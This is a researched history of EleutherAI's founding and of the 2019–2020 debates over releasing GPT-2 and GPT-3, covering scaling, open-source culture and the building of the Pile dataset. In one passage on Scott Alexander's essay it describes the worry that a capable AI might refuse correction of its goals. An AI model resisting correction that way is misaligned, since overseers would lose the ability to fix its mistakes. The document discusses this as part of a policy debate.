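# Alignment interest and open-source hacker culture in EleutherAI's early Discord community

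## GPT-3, open models and AI alignment in 2020

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a public Discord server where volunteers tried to build a copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model, and give it away. Some feared that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, others mainly wanted powerful models to be free to use and study, and many held both views. This mix makes the group a rare case of people arguing over whether to publish a powerful AI system while they were building one.

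### GPT-3 and scaling

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It calculates its predictions using a huge number of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a program gives the network a passage, compares its prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that word more probable. The program repeats this across billions of words. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and anyone with the file that contains them can run, modify and inspect the model.

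OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages and the rest from books and Wikipedia (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see how much size affected performance.

A model that continues text can do many other tasks if the user writes the task as text to continue. Given a few English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence, GPT-3 continues in French, with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning and found that it depended heavily on model size. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, worked examples raised GPT-3's score from 76% to 86%, against a previous record of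 68%. The same examples made the smallest model almost 20% worse. GPT-3 still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with judging whether one sentence follows from another. But human readers had trouble telling its news articles from those written by people, and that result contributed to the debate about misuse.

OpenAI had reasons to invest in larger models. Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, data and computing power, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had measured its effect in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts, falls as a power law in each of the three ingredients, so every doubling of an ingredient multiplies the loss by the same factor, slightly below one. The gain per doubling is only a few percent, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out,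 but it is predictable, so a laboratory can estimate the improvement before it spends the money. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the best model size grows as computing power to the 0.73, and the best amount of data as computing power to the 0.27. A laboratory with ten times the computing power should therefore train a model about five times larger on not quite twice the data.

Nobody could tell from those curves what a model with a lower loss would be able to do. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, was more than a hundred times smaller and mostly lacked the few-shot ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on GPT-3 whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more text. The computer scientist Pedro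 Domingos was less impressed, and told GeekWire that GPT-3 was "not a fundamental advance", just existing technology scaled up. This was little comfort to anyone worried about AI. Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told VentureBeat in early 2021 that GPT-3 was strong evidence that powerful models might need only current techniques.

### What OpenAI let outsiders do

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, citing the risk of misuse, but it did not release GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced a commercial API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text to OpenAI's computers and gets text back. Users could try GPT-3 on almost any task in English, steer it with examples, and tune it on their own datasets without owning the hardware. However, access was limited to a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live and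 cut off uses such as spam and harassment. A programme for academics started with a very small number of researchers and had tens of thousands of applicants. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer who first heard of the volunteers in August 2020 and later worked with them, recalled in EleutherAI's retrospective on its first year that he had been "one of the salty people" still waiting for access.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. The API brought in money for research, the models were so large that few outsiders could afford to run them, and a company can respond to misuse of a model it runs itself but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The second reason looks weak given how many people wanted to try. The third is hard to dispute factually, and much of the later argument over EleutherAI's own releases was about how much it should matter.

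Without the weights, outsiders could not run GPT-3 privately, keep a version that OpenAI had retired, or retrain it in ways the API did not offer. They also could not trace the steps inside the model that led to an answer, as interpretability researchers try to do. They had no access to the training data either. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a later statement to a US Senate forum, Stella Biderman argued that people who can search a model's training data can check whether an output is made up or drawn from that data, and that closed models prevent this check. Biderman was by then EleutherAI's executive director and was asking for public money for open research, but her technical point does not depend on that request.

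On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3. Other customers kept access to the API, and OpenAI (2020) promised that nothing would change for them, but only Microsoft got the code. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and it presented the deal as a way to democratise AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that OpenAI "should be renamed ClosedAI"; Domingos, in the same article, accepted that the company needed to earn money. The volunteers had started two months before the licence was announced, so it cannot have been their first motive, but it did give them something to oppose. In January 2021 Biderman told the server that the cloud company offering them hardware was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly".

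### The alignment worry and the case against publishing

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. Much of the early argument about it took place in the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. One essay from that community, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, describes the basic fear that people might learn to build a superintelligent AI before they learn how to tell it what they want.

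Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) argued that a mistake in an AI's goal could be worse than an ordinary software fault. He started from the programmer's old complaint that computers do what people tell them to do, not what they meant. When Google Maps sends a driver towards a cliff, Google patches it. An AI more capable than its makers might not accept the patch, because a system built to pursue a goal has no reason to welcome a change of goal, even if it can work out that the goal was a mistake.

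Alexander wrote the essay in response to the founding of OpenAI, whose leaders then planned to make their work freely available, and it became a standard statement of the case against openness. It imagines a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Good can win only with a head start. If Dr. Good publishes, Dr. Amoral can download the work and skip the tests, and everyone then has to move as fast as the most careless developer. This is the fear of acceleration, that openness makes dangerous AI arrive sooner. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, made much the same argument in an early email, quoted by Simon Willison's Weblog (2024), that open-sourcing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI.

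The argument depends on two assumptions that Alexander stated, that AI will jump quickly from modest to superhuman ability (a "hard takeoff") and that it will be difficult to control. If progress is slow and control is easy, sharing has the advantage of keeping any single owner from gaining too much power. The argument also relied on a third assumption that was harder to see in 2015, that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* in 2026 that the early critics had expected this because they did not yet know about computing power and scaling. Someone who downloads a finished model can use it but cannot easily build the next one. This considerably weakens the Dr. Amoral story, though the downloaded model can still be misused.

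Others in and around the community made finer distinctions about what to share. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that sharing source code and scientific results could make a race so close that the winner would have no time for any safety method that causes delay. He favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals, and thought openness in general might keep a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit close to the rationalists, was more guarded even about safety work. Under the policy in its *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), most of its results would stay internal unless somebody made a case for releasing them. MIRI feared that a real understanding of alignment might also help make AI systems more capable, much as probability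 theory had helped people invent machine learning. It also had practical reasons, including the time it takes to write up half-formed ideas for strangers. Some people worried even about announcing progress. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes a former belief that announcing a milestone would make rivals race harder, and a later conclusion that they would race about as hard either way.

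### Hacker culture and open source

Hacker culture is the custom of building things for the challenge, sharing them freely and judging people by what they make. The term doesn't refer here to breaking into computers. In EleutherAI's retrospective, Biderman claimed the word "hacker" in its original sense, for someone who enjoys "the intellectual challenge of creatively overcoming limitations" of software. Horace He, another member, wrote there that the server was full of people without traditional credentials. The custom is also partly self-interested because, as Bostrom observed, programmers who give their work away show employers what they can do.

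Hacker culture's great practical success is open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on. The Linux operating system was developed this way. The same tradition produced the maxim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people inspect a program, someone will find each fault and someone will know how to fix it. On this view, openness is a safety measure, because only the owner and attackers look for faults in a secret system. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) applied the maxim to research done in public. They also cited a precedent in machine learning, where, to support a free journal, forty researchers had resigned from the board of one that charged for access.

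A language model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download, is only partly comparable to Linux. No one can read its billions of parameters the way a programmer reads code. Inspecting them requires experiments, and in 2020 few people knew which ones to run. Fixes to Linux also spread with the next update, whereas nobody can make someone who has downloaded a model replace it with a safer one.

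### Where the two outlooks met and parted

Hackers and people worried about alignment both distrusted company secrecy. Hackers resented systems they couldn't open up and inspect. People worried about alignment objected that firms selling AI have an incentive to play down its risks and discourage people from probing it, a complaint EleutherAI made in its retrospective. Both groups also wanted to know how the models worked. EleutherAI's *why release a large language model* joined the two interests by arguing that interpretability research needs access to the model itself, and that the first transformative AI might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing designs. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. If it does resemble existing designs, a home-made GPT-3 would also be useful for safety research.

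Open-source hackers and people concerned about alignment disagreed over whether to share dangerous technology. Open-source advocates tend to assume that bad actors will get it anyway, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders ignorant. Alexander argued that sharing works only where people survive their mistakes and can correct them. The fear of speeding up AI development is a broader objection, because it applies even to models that are harmless in themselves. Phang and colleagues listed faster discovery among the benefits of working in the open, but a reader who thinks AI is arriving too soon would consider it a harm. Few people took either view to its limit, however. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of one quadrillion parameters, and Bostrom wanted outsiders to help with safety work. The remaining disagreement was over where a model like GPT-3 stood between a useful tool and a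 real danger, and whether copying it would speed up the development of the next one.

### The Discord server

People argued about this on Discord, a free chat service popular with video game players and an unusual choice for a research group. A Discord "server" is a community's own space, divided into channels for conversations on different subjects. EleutherAI had general channels, for anything from casual talk to technical research, and channels for particular projects. Anyone could join, there was no formal membership, and everybody could read everything apart from a few administrators' channels. Many members used pseudonyms. The programmer Phil Wang, for instance, posted as lucidrains. Since members did nearly all the work in writing, a newcomer could search the history and see how the others had reached a decision.

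Bostrom had once described an extreme form of openness in which a laboratory's microphones and webcams would always be on, so that outsiders could listen to the researchers and even join in. The Discord server came close to that in text. MIRI had done the opposite and reported that its researchers thought more freely in private, while Phang and colleagues found that the joking tone of an open server made people readier to share rough guesses and failed experiments. Both accounts are self-reports, and both may be right, since MIRI's staff were afraid of what their ideas might lead to, while a beginner on Discord is more likely to be afraid of looking foolish. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that they could think hard before each major release but could not scrutinize every conversation as closely, and they relied on the community's norms to keep harmful information out of it.

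## Connor Leahy's GPT-2 copy and the decision to withhold it, 2019

In 2019, a year before EleutherAI's Discord server existed, Connor Leahy was an undergraduate in Munich who had trained his own version of GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. He announced that he would release it, asked the public to talk him out of it, and decided within a week not to release it.

### OpenAI holds back GPT-2

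OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. It could continue an opening passage with a page of coherent prose, although it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI published a paper but released only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth the size of the largest. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed fake news, impersonation, spam and automated abuse among the misuses the company feared. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the larger versions an experiment, conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the consequences.

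In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a "staged release", in which it would release larger versions as it learned how people used the smaller ones. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the steps as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, the figures people used at the time.

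Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on interviews with many of the people involved. A senior member of OpenAI told him that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". Progress was rapid, the member argued, and researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publication habits while it still looked like a joke.

Many academics thought the affair was a publicity stunt. Shevlane explains the suspicion well by pointing out that a laboratory can hardly call its model dangerous without implying that it is a breakthrough, and researchers care a great deal about who gets credit for breakthroughs.

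In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) made a careful early argument for release. He estimated that training a copy would take a month and cost about $50,000, or twice that with trial and error, so withholding the model would delay a copy by at least a couple of months. Howard thought that time was worth having, since people who find computer security flaws are expected to warn others before publishing the details, and an attack that comes without warning (a "zero-day") can do enormous damage. But a government that wanted to swing a foreign election could easily afford $100,000, while most of the people who might defend against it could not. Howard concluded that he did not know what OpenAI should do.

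Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) was more confident. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, which lose most of their power once people know about them. He argued that Photoshop did little harm because everybody learned that photographs can be faked. He also feared that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and end the open culture that had let the field move so quickly.

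Eric Zelikman (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the number of fakes was more dangerous than any single one. GPT-2 could inexpensively astroturf any cause by producing endless short, varied comments in support of it. Zhang's argument has a gap here, because knowing that fake comments exist does not help a reader work out how many people in a discussion are real. Zelikman expected somebody to copy the model within months, but he still thought OpenAI was right to withhold it, partly because researchers needed practice on a case where mistakes would do little harm.

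### A student's copy

Leahy had admired OpenAI, but he thought it was withholding the full GPT-2 model out of corporate greed. He told Shevlane that he saw "a big entity that's hoarding information", and that making something off limits only makes it more enticing to a hacker. OpenAI had published the code that defined the model's structure, and he reckoned this was 80% of what he needed. He had to write the rest, including the programs that collected the text and fed it to the model.

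Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) describes how he copied the model. He had taught himself machine learning in his spare time, and had never before used a model of GPT-2's type or a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip. The work took about 200 hours, mostly in a university computer lab in April and May, and cost him 600 to 800 euros for storage, data collection and tests. Google provided the expensive part, the use of TPUs, for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud, which lends them to researchers.

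The first TPUs that Google lent Leahy did not have enough memory for the full model, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff wrote to ask for feedback. He told them he was trying to build GPT-2 and would need a whole "pod", a large cluster of the chips. They gave him one, and he told Shevlane that he almost fell off his chair when the email came. Leahy valued the computing time at about $43,000, close to what Howard had guessed for a single training run. He thought somebody at Google found the situation funny. One of the students who later copied GPT-2 at Brown University had a likelier explanation, that Google was competing with the chip maker Nvidia and wanted people to train large models on its own chips.

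On 6 June 2019 Leahy published the technical post together with a much longer essay of about 11,000 words, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He said he would release the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He opened the essay by asking to be refuted, and said he would be happy to say "oops" and change course. He argued that releasing GPT-2 might lead people to deal better with the misinformation they already met online. He also warned that a program for detecting fake text would not remove the need for trust, because people would then have to trust the program.

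Leahy had already put two smaller models online. One was slightly larger than anything OpenAI had released by then, and he released it before asking anyone's opinion. He later changed his mind only about releasing the largest model.

### Two conversations

The essay spread beyond machine learning to cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy. Leahy thought most people who answered him favoured release. He had also emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with its head of policy, Jack Clark, and GPT-2 researchers Alec Radford and Jeff Wu.

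Clark talked about misuse in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples such as Russia's disinformation campaign during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy told Shevlane that this made him think the consequences of a release would be worse than he had thought. The conversation also changed his picture of OpenAI, whose staff turned out to be "just dudes", but he was still inclined to publish.

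Leahy then spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, an organisation Leahy greatly admired. Shlegeris granted that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little harm, since a machine for "babbling text" was minor compared with the AI systems that might come later. He was more concerned about how people would treat those later systems. He argued that a laboratory will rush if it expects rivals to overtake it and colleagues to mock it whenever it pauses, and that one day it may rush with something nobody can control. OpenAI's pause over GPT-2 may have been unnecessary, but Shlegeris wanted researchers to get used to respecting such pauses before one mattered.

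Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that he did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and that the existing rule in the field was "publish everything or we will make fun of you". On 13 June he announced in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of his first essay. Clark had somewhat changed Leahy's estimate of the harm, but Leahy based his decision on an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being harmful.

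Leahy wanted researchers to respect one another's safety concerns even when the concerns turned out to be mistaken. His argument therefore holds even when a particular concern is wrong, but it is also easy to abuse. A company with a commercial reason for secrecy could claim the same respect, and many of OpenAI's critics believed it was doing that.

### How weak the copy was

Leahy had meanwhile learned that his model was much worse than the original, and he published the comparison the same day in his *Addendum* (2019). The comparison uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. For a text of *N* words (strictly, tokens), perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one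 in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten words.

| Test | Kind of text | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy | Record before GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 | 39.14 |
| LAMBADA | Last words of long passages | 8.63 | 109.47 | 99 |
| PTB | Newspaper text | 36.51 | 202.29 | 46.54 |

The copy did not match even the older records listed in OpenAI's announcement, which GPT-2 had beaten. The LAMBADA result is the most informative, because GPT-2's ability to keep track of a whole passage made its long texts convincing. Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous as a text generator than the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

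Leahy had not noticed earlier that his copy was weaker than GPT-2 because his tests were faulty. In *Addendum*, he admitted that he had let training text leak into the test data, which inflates a model's scores, and had used metrics whose mathematics he did not understand. He had as much hardware as OpenAI and code that followed the paper closely, and he assumed that his model would be as good. Rowan Zellers, who led the team that built a similar model called Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data, and that another month and more money would have produced far better results. Leahy's failure is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-2 was hard to copy.

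### Symbol, status and the unilateralist's curse

Leahy's model hardly worked, so withholding it was not much of a sacrifice, and he said the decision was mostly symbolic. His one practical worry was that somebody could continue training from his parameters and reach a strong model with less computing power than starting from scratch would need. But he had already published the code and believed the model's faults were easy to fix, so withholding the parameters could have delayed a determined imitator only slightly.

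People in the rationalist community argued about Leahy's motives. One sceptic thought he had withheld the model because important people treated him with respect, and that he would have released it out of spite if they had made the same argument with an insult. The sceptic also pointed out that Leahy had presented the model as a historic achievement and it turned out not to work, and suggested that writing a solemn essay about responsibility let him stay relevant.

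Others replied that an hour of friendly attention from OpenAI, the most prestigious party involved, had not changed Leahy's decision, and that he had answered rude strangers as seriously as polite ones. Leahy added that discovering the failure had pushed him towards release, since it left less to worry about. These replies rule out the crudest version of the theory, but not a subtler one. Shlegeris worked at an organisation that Leahy looked up to, and nobody can say whether Leahy would have taken the same argument as well from someone else.

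The same discussion raised a more general problem, which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, and each follows their own judgment, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group, even if they all want the common good, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Suppose five teams have a copy of a model that it would be a mistake to release. If each team independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly deciding to release it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty teams, it is about 88%. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases.

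Leahy's admirers thought he had shown how to escape the unilateralist's curse by explaining his plan and waiting for objections. A critic answered that he should have written to OpenAI privately and given it a few days before issuing what amounted to a public ultimatum. That would have been more courteous, but Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if the plan had stayed private. Most of Leahy's correspondents wanted him to publish, so he would have released the model if he had followed the majority, but one person's good argument persuaded him to withhold it.

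### The Brown University copy

Unlike Leahy, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their model. It went online in August 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and scored nearly as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They had adapted the code that Zellers's team had published for Grover. Like Leahy, they had free TPUs from Google, whose staff asked them to release the model quietly after the attention Leahy had attracted.

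In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that delaying a model's release protects people only if the model is hard to copy, and that many people could copy GPT-2, since two students with no experience of language modelling had done so for an estimated $50,000. They also thought large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. They had emailed the GPT-2 researchers technical questions and got no answer. Unlike Leahy, they did not discuss their release with OpenAI's policy staff beforehand.

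They had a strong factual case about copying but did not answer Shlegeris, who had never claimed that the delay would keep GPT-2 out of anyone's hands. Other groups did behave as he hoped. The Israeli company AI21 thought people were exaggerating the fake-news risk but still followed OpenAI's schedule, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Fear of bad publicity probably helped too. Shevlane counts the staged release as a partial success that kept a comparable model away from malicious users for about four to seven months. A few defectors were enough to end the delay, as the curse would suggest. In September the software company Salesforce published a model slightly larger than GPT-2.

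OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a survey had rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model added little danger. Solaiman and colleagues cautioned that they could not tell from monitoring public forums what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Leahy then published his own inferior copy.

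OpenAI and its former staff later disagreed about whether the caution had been worthwhile. In 2025 the company wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that this assumption had played no part (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). By 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). That makes the original alarm look quaint, but GPT-2 alone doesn't settle whether a habit of caution meant for later, stronger systems is worthwhile.

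### What carried over to 2020

The affair left Leahy better equipped for a larger project. He had working code for training language models on TPUs, and Google's programme gave him more computing time after his posts. He also knew people at OpenAI and MIRI, who had been much readier to talk to an unknown student than he had expected.

Leahy had not settled how far the norm of waiting before release extended. In 2019 he agreed to withhold his GPT-2 copy to give OpenAI more time, and OpenAI published the full model five months later. With GPT-3, OpenAI offered paid access and set no date for releasing the weights. Anyone who wanted to copy that model had to decide whether they still owed OpenAI the same patience, and in 2021 EleutherAI argued publicly for release.

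## The founding of the server and the making of the Pile, July to December 2020

According to Connor Leahy, the volunteers began copying GPT-3 before asking whether it was a good idea. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast *Episode 3*, recorded about two years later, he called the start a hobby project of "just some bored hackers" stuck at home in the pandemic.

### A joke on another server

On 3 July 2020 Leahy shared a Google paper in TPU Podcast, the programmer Shawn Presser's machine-learning Discord server. The paper was about GShard, a method for spreading one very large model across many chips. According to EleutherAI's *FAQ*, Leahy added "lets give OpenAI a run for their money like the good ol' days", and Leo Gao replied "this but unironically". Leahy was presumably referring to the previous year, when he had copied GPT-2. He still had free TPUs from Google, which made the idea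 more feasible than it sounded.

According to EleutherAI's retrospective (2021), the enthusiasts filled Presser's text-model channels with their plans, then started their own server, which they called LibreAI. Leahy soon announced a better name, EleutherAI, after a vote that drew several good suggestions but few votes. The name, proposed by a member known as goolulusaurs, comes from *eleutheria*, the ancient Greek for liberty, and like LibreAI it had nothing to do with alignment.

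Sources give both 3 July and 7 July 2020 as the founding date. The joke was made on 3 July, and the separate server was created on 7 July. The later date is better because the server was the whole organisation and EleutherAI celebrated the server's anniversary. VentureBeat named Leahy, Gao and Sid Black as the founders.

The founders gave somewhat different reasons for what they did. EleutherAI's retrospective said safety research was "always" a primary motivation. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that they had no supercomputer, did not expect to get far, and thought seriously about the purpose only once people began offering resources. A later EleutherAI retrospective credited the server to "some TPU enthusiasts". Presser recalled a similar mood in the WIRED article *The Battle Over Books3 Could Change AI Forever*, saying that "not that much" had seemed to stand in their way. Michaël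 Trazzi, an outsider, wrote on the forum LessWrong that people who have copied GPT-2 and have plenty of computing power will naturally try GPT-3.

The account that the founders began the project as a hobby is more convincing for the first weeks, because it doesn't flatter them. But Leahy had been taking advice from a MIRI researcher a year earlier, and the *FAQ*, part of which dates from October 2020, credits him with setting "the group's alignment vision". He probably started for fun and had a safety argument ready when the project began to look possible.

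### Who joined

Few early members came from academic machine learning. Phang and colleagues described them as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Of the ten members who wrote about themselves in EleutherAI's retrospective, several had joined more or less by accident. Laurence Golding, a web developer, was bored when he found the server through a Reddit post, and he spent the next month collecting and cleaning data. Janko Prester, a web designer and developer, found that machine-learning engineers hate JavaScript but still need someone to write it.

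Stella Biderman, a mathematician who called herself a hacker in the original sense, joined the server in the summer of 2020. A friend hoped the people and ideas there would lift her out of "a depressive funk", and they did. She liked that nobody on the server asked "who am I to try to do this". Charles Foster only read at first, but he immediately sensed that the project would be big, and he enjoyed being among strangers and people using pseudonyms. Jason Phang, a doctoral student at New York University, called the server "an AI hacking lab" and a replacement for office water-cooler conversations.

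Shivanshu Purohit came to EleutherAI's server for access to a model. He had heard about the group on a Discord server run by the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher, and wondered how such a "rag-tag" collection of people could dare to copy GPT-3. He watched from a distance and began to think they might manage it. The others talked about alignment so much that he started to think about AI safety for the first time. Friends from the server later helped him find his first stable job.

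Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, joined in early 2021, too late to work on the Pile, reasoning that "it cannot hurt to stick around". He was soon helping with training code, papers and the website. Sid Black wrote no reflections for the retrospective and appears in it mainly through old chat messages, including one cursing the software library he was using to train models.

Gao described the members as volunteers "working on stuff for fun" and joked that no other Discord server had so many publications. Leahy valued the group because it gave him hope and showed that a few ambitious friends could still affect the future. Horace He wrote that those who stayed had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". He meant this as praise for people without credentials, but anyone who feared faster AI progress could have said the same thing as a criticism.

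EleutherAI collected these accounts for its own birthday, so they come from people who stayed and were pleased with the result. Volunteers who drifted away, or who decided that the project was reckless, are missing. The ten contributors still wrote strikingly little about alignment. The retrospective's unsigned text says alignment is "at the core of what motivates us", but only Purohit described coming to worry about advanced AI. Gao mentioned alignment only as something people discussed. The contributors may have been asked only for fond memories, but their accounts are consistent with a group in which a few people cared a great deal about alignment and the others picked up some of it by being there.

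### How the volunteers worked

A project usually began when someone read a new paper and tried something out. If the first experiment looked promising, that person recruited others on the server, asked for a share of the group's computing power and perhaps opened a channel. Phang and colleagues compared these channels to an informal newsletter, because members who weren't involved in a project still read its channel and sometimes offered help. According to the server's *FAQ*, Gao led work on the dataset, Black led model training, and Biderman coordinated projects and looked after the documentation.

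Open-source software projects work in a similar way. Anyone can watch the discussion, fix something small and take on more if the fix is good. Phang and colleagues knew people with little background in computing who became core contributors within weeks. The *FAQ* invited beginners to read along but sent them elsewhere for basic questions. The server was still more open than some later projects with similar aims, such as BigScience, a large collaboration that built an open language model and used an invitation-only chat.

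Unlike Linux, which a programmer can work on at home, a copy of GPT-3 can't be trained on a home computer. Members considered pooling volunteers' graphics cards, as the Folding@home project does for research on proteins. They decided against it because training was too sensitive to spread across such a network, too few people would join, and a malicious participant could spoil the result. Instead, they relied on TPUs that Google lent them and could take back at any moment. The *FAQ* summarised the plan for getting more as "please, sir, may I have some more?" The Eye, an archive of large datasets, stored their files for free. Leahy told the Open Source Initiative that the man behind it was known only as The Archivist and might be an international fugitive, which he called "a fun hacker story".

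Relying on volunteers also caused problems. Phang and colleagues reported that people lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it. Documentation was among the work delayed. The paper on the Pile promised a datasheet, a standard description of where data comes from and how people may use it. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) supplied it a year later in *Datasheet for the Pile*, with the placeholder "[date]" still unfilled in two places.

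Working in public also made it easy for outsiders to take an idea and publish it without credit, and a company with more hardware could finish the experiments first. Members sometimes cited their own tweets as evidence of who had thought of something first, but they mostly accepted the loss. The loss mattered because credit was all that most of them earned. Biderman and colleagues noted that people who collected new data for the Pile were invited to co-author the paper.

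For anyone who shared MIRI's worries, the more serious weakness was that nobody screened conversations for dangerous ideas. Phang and colleagues acknowledged the danger, writing that AI research might contribute to "catastrophic or even existential risks".

### Building the Pile

The volunteers needed training data, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was the obvious substitute, but its ready-made text files are full of menus, page footers and other unwanted text, which EleutherAI's retrospective called an "abject horror". Other groups had published cleaner extracts, but CC-100 had only about 300 gibibytes (GiB, slightly larger than gigabytes) of English, and C4 took so much computing power to prepare that its maintainers recommended a cloud service. Both also came entirely from Common Crawl, whereas OpenAI had mixed web pages with books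 and Wikipedia.

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) described a dataset that took the mixture much further, combining 22 sources, 14 of them new as datasets for language models. It held 825 GiB of text in 211 million documents. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a model learns a new subject from a fairly small amount of text about it, so many good sources should produce broader knowledge than one enormous source.

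The job suited volunteers because each person could prepare a source without waiting for the others. Travis Hoppe processed court opinions and medical abstracts, Foster handled patents, and Black handled video subtitles, computer code and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Golding removed duplicate documents. Gao led the project, wrote most of the central code and put the final dataset together. Members worked without funding, collected most of the material during the summer and published the paper on New Year's Day 2021.

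They could not read 825 GiB of text, so they often judged quality by other people's approval. For OpenWebText2, they gathered web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept those with a score of at least three. This was similar to how OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training data, and OpenWebText2 extended a collection by Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the students who had copied GPT-2 at Brown University. For code, they took projects with more than 100 "stars" on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. For Common Crawl, they went back to the original pages, removed unwanted material with a better program, and trained a classifier to pick pages that resembled OpenWebText2.

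They also repeated the better sources in the training text. Counting these repeats, the text totals 1,254 GiB. Wikipedia, at 6.4 GiB and three passes, provides about 1.5% of it.

| Source | Kind of text | Size in GiB | Passes | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile-CC | Web pages from Common Crawl | 227 | 1 | 18.1% |
| PubMed Central | Medical papers | 90 | 2 | 14.4% |
| Books3 | Books | 101 | 1.5 | 12.1% |
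| OpenWebText2 | Web pages linked on Reddit | 63 | 2 | 10.0% |
| arXiv | Papers, mainly in mathematics, physics and computing | 56 | 2 | 9.0% |
| GitHub | Computer code | 95 | 1 | 7.6% |
| FreeLaw | US court opinions | 51 | 1.5 | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | Questions and answers | 32 | 2 | 5.1% |
| 14 others | Patents, subtitles, Wikipedia, chat logs, emails and more | 109 | 1.5 to 3 | 17.6% |

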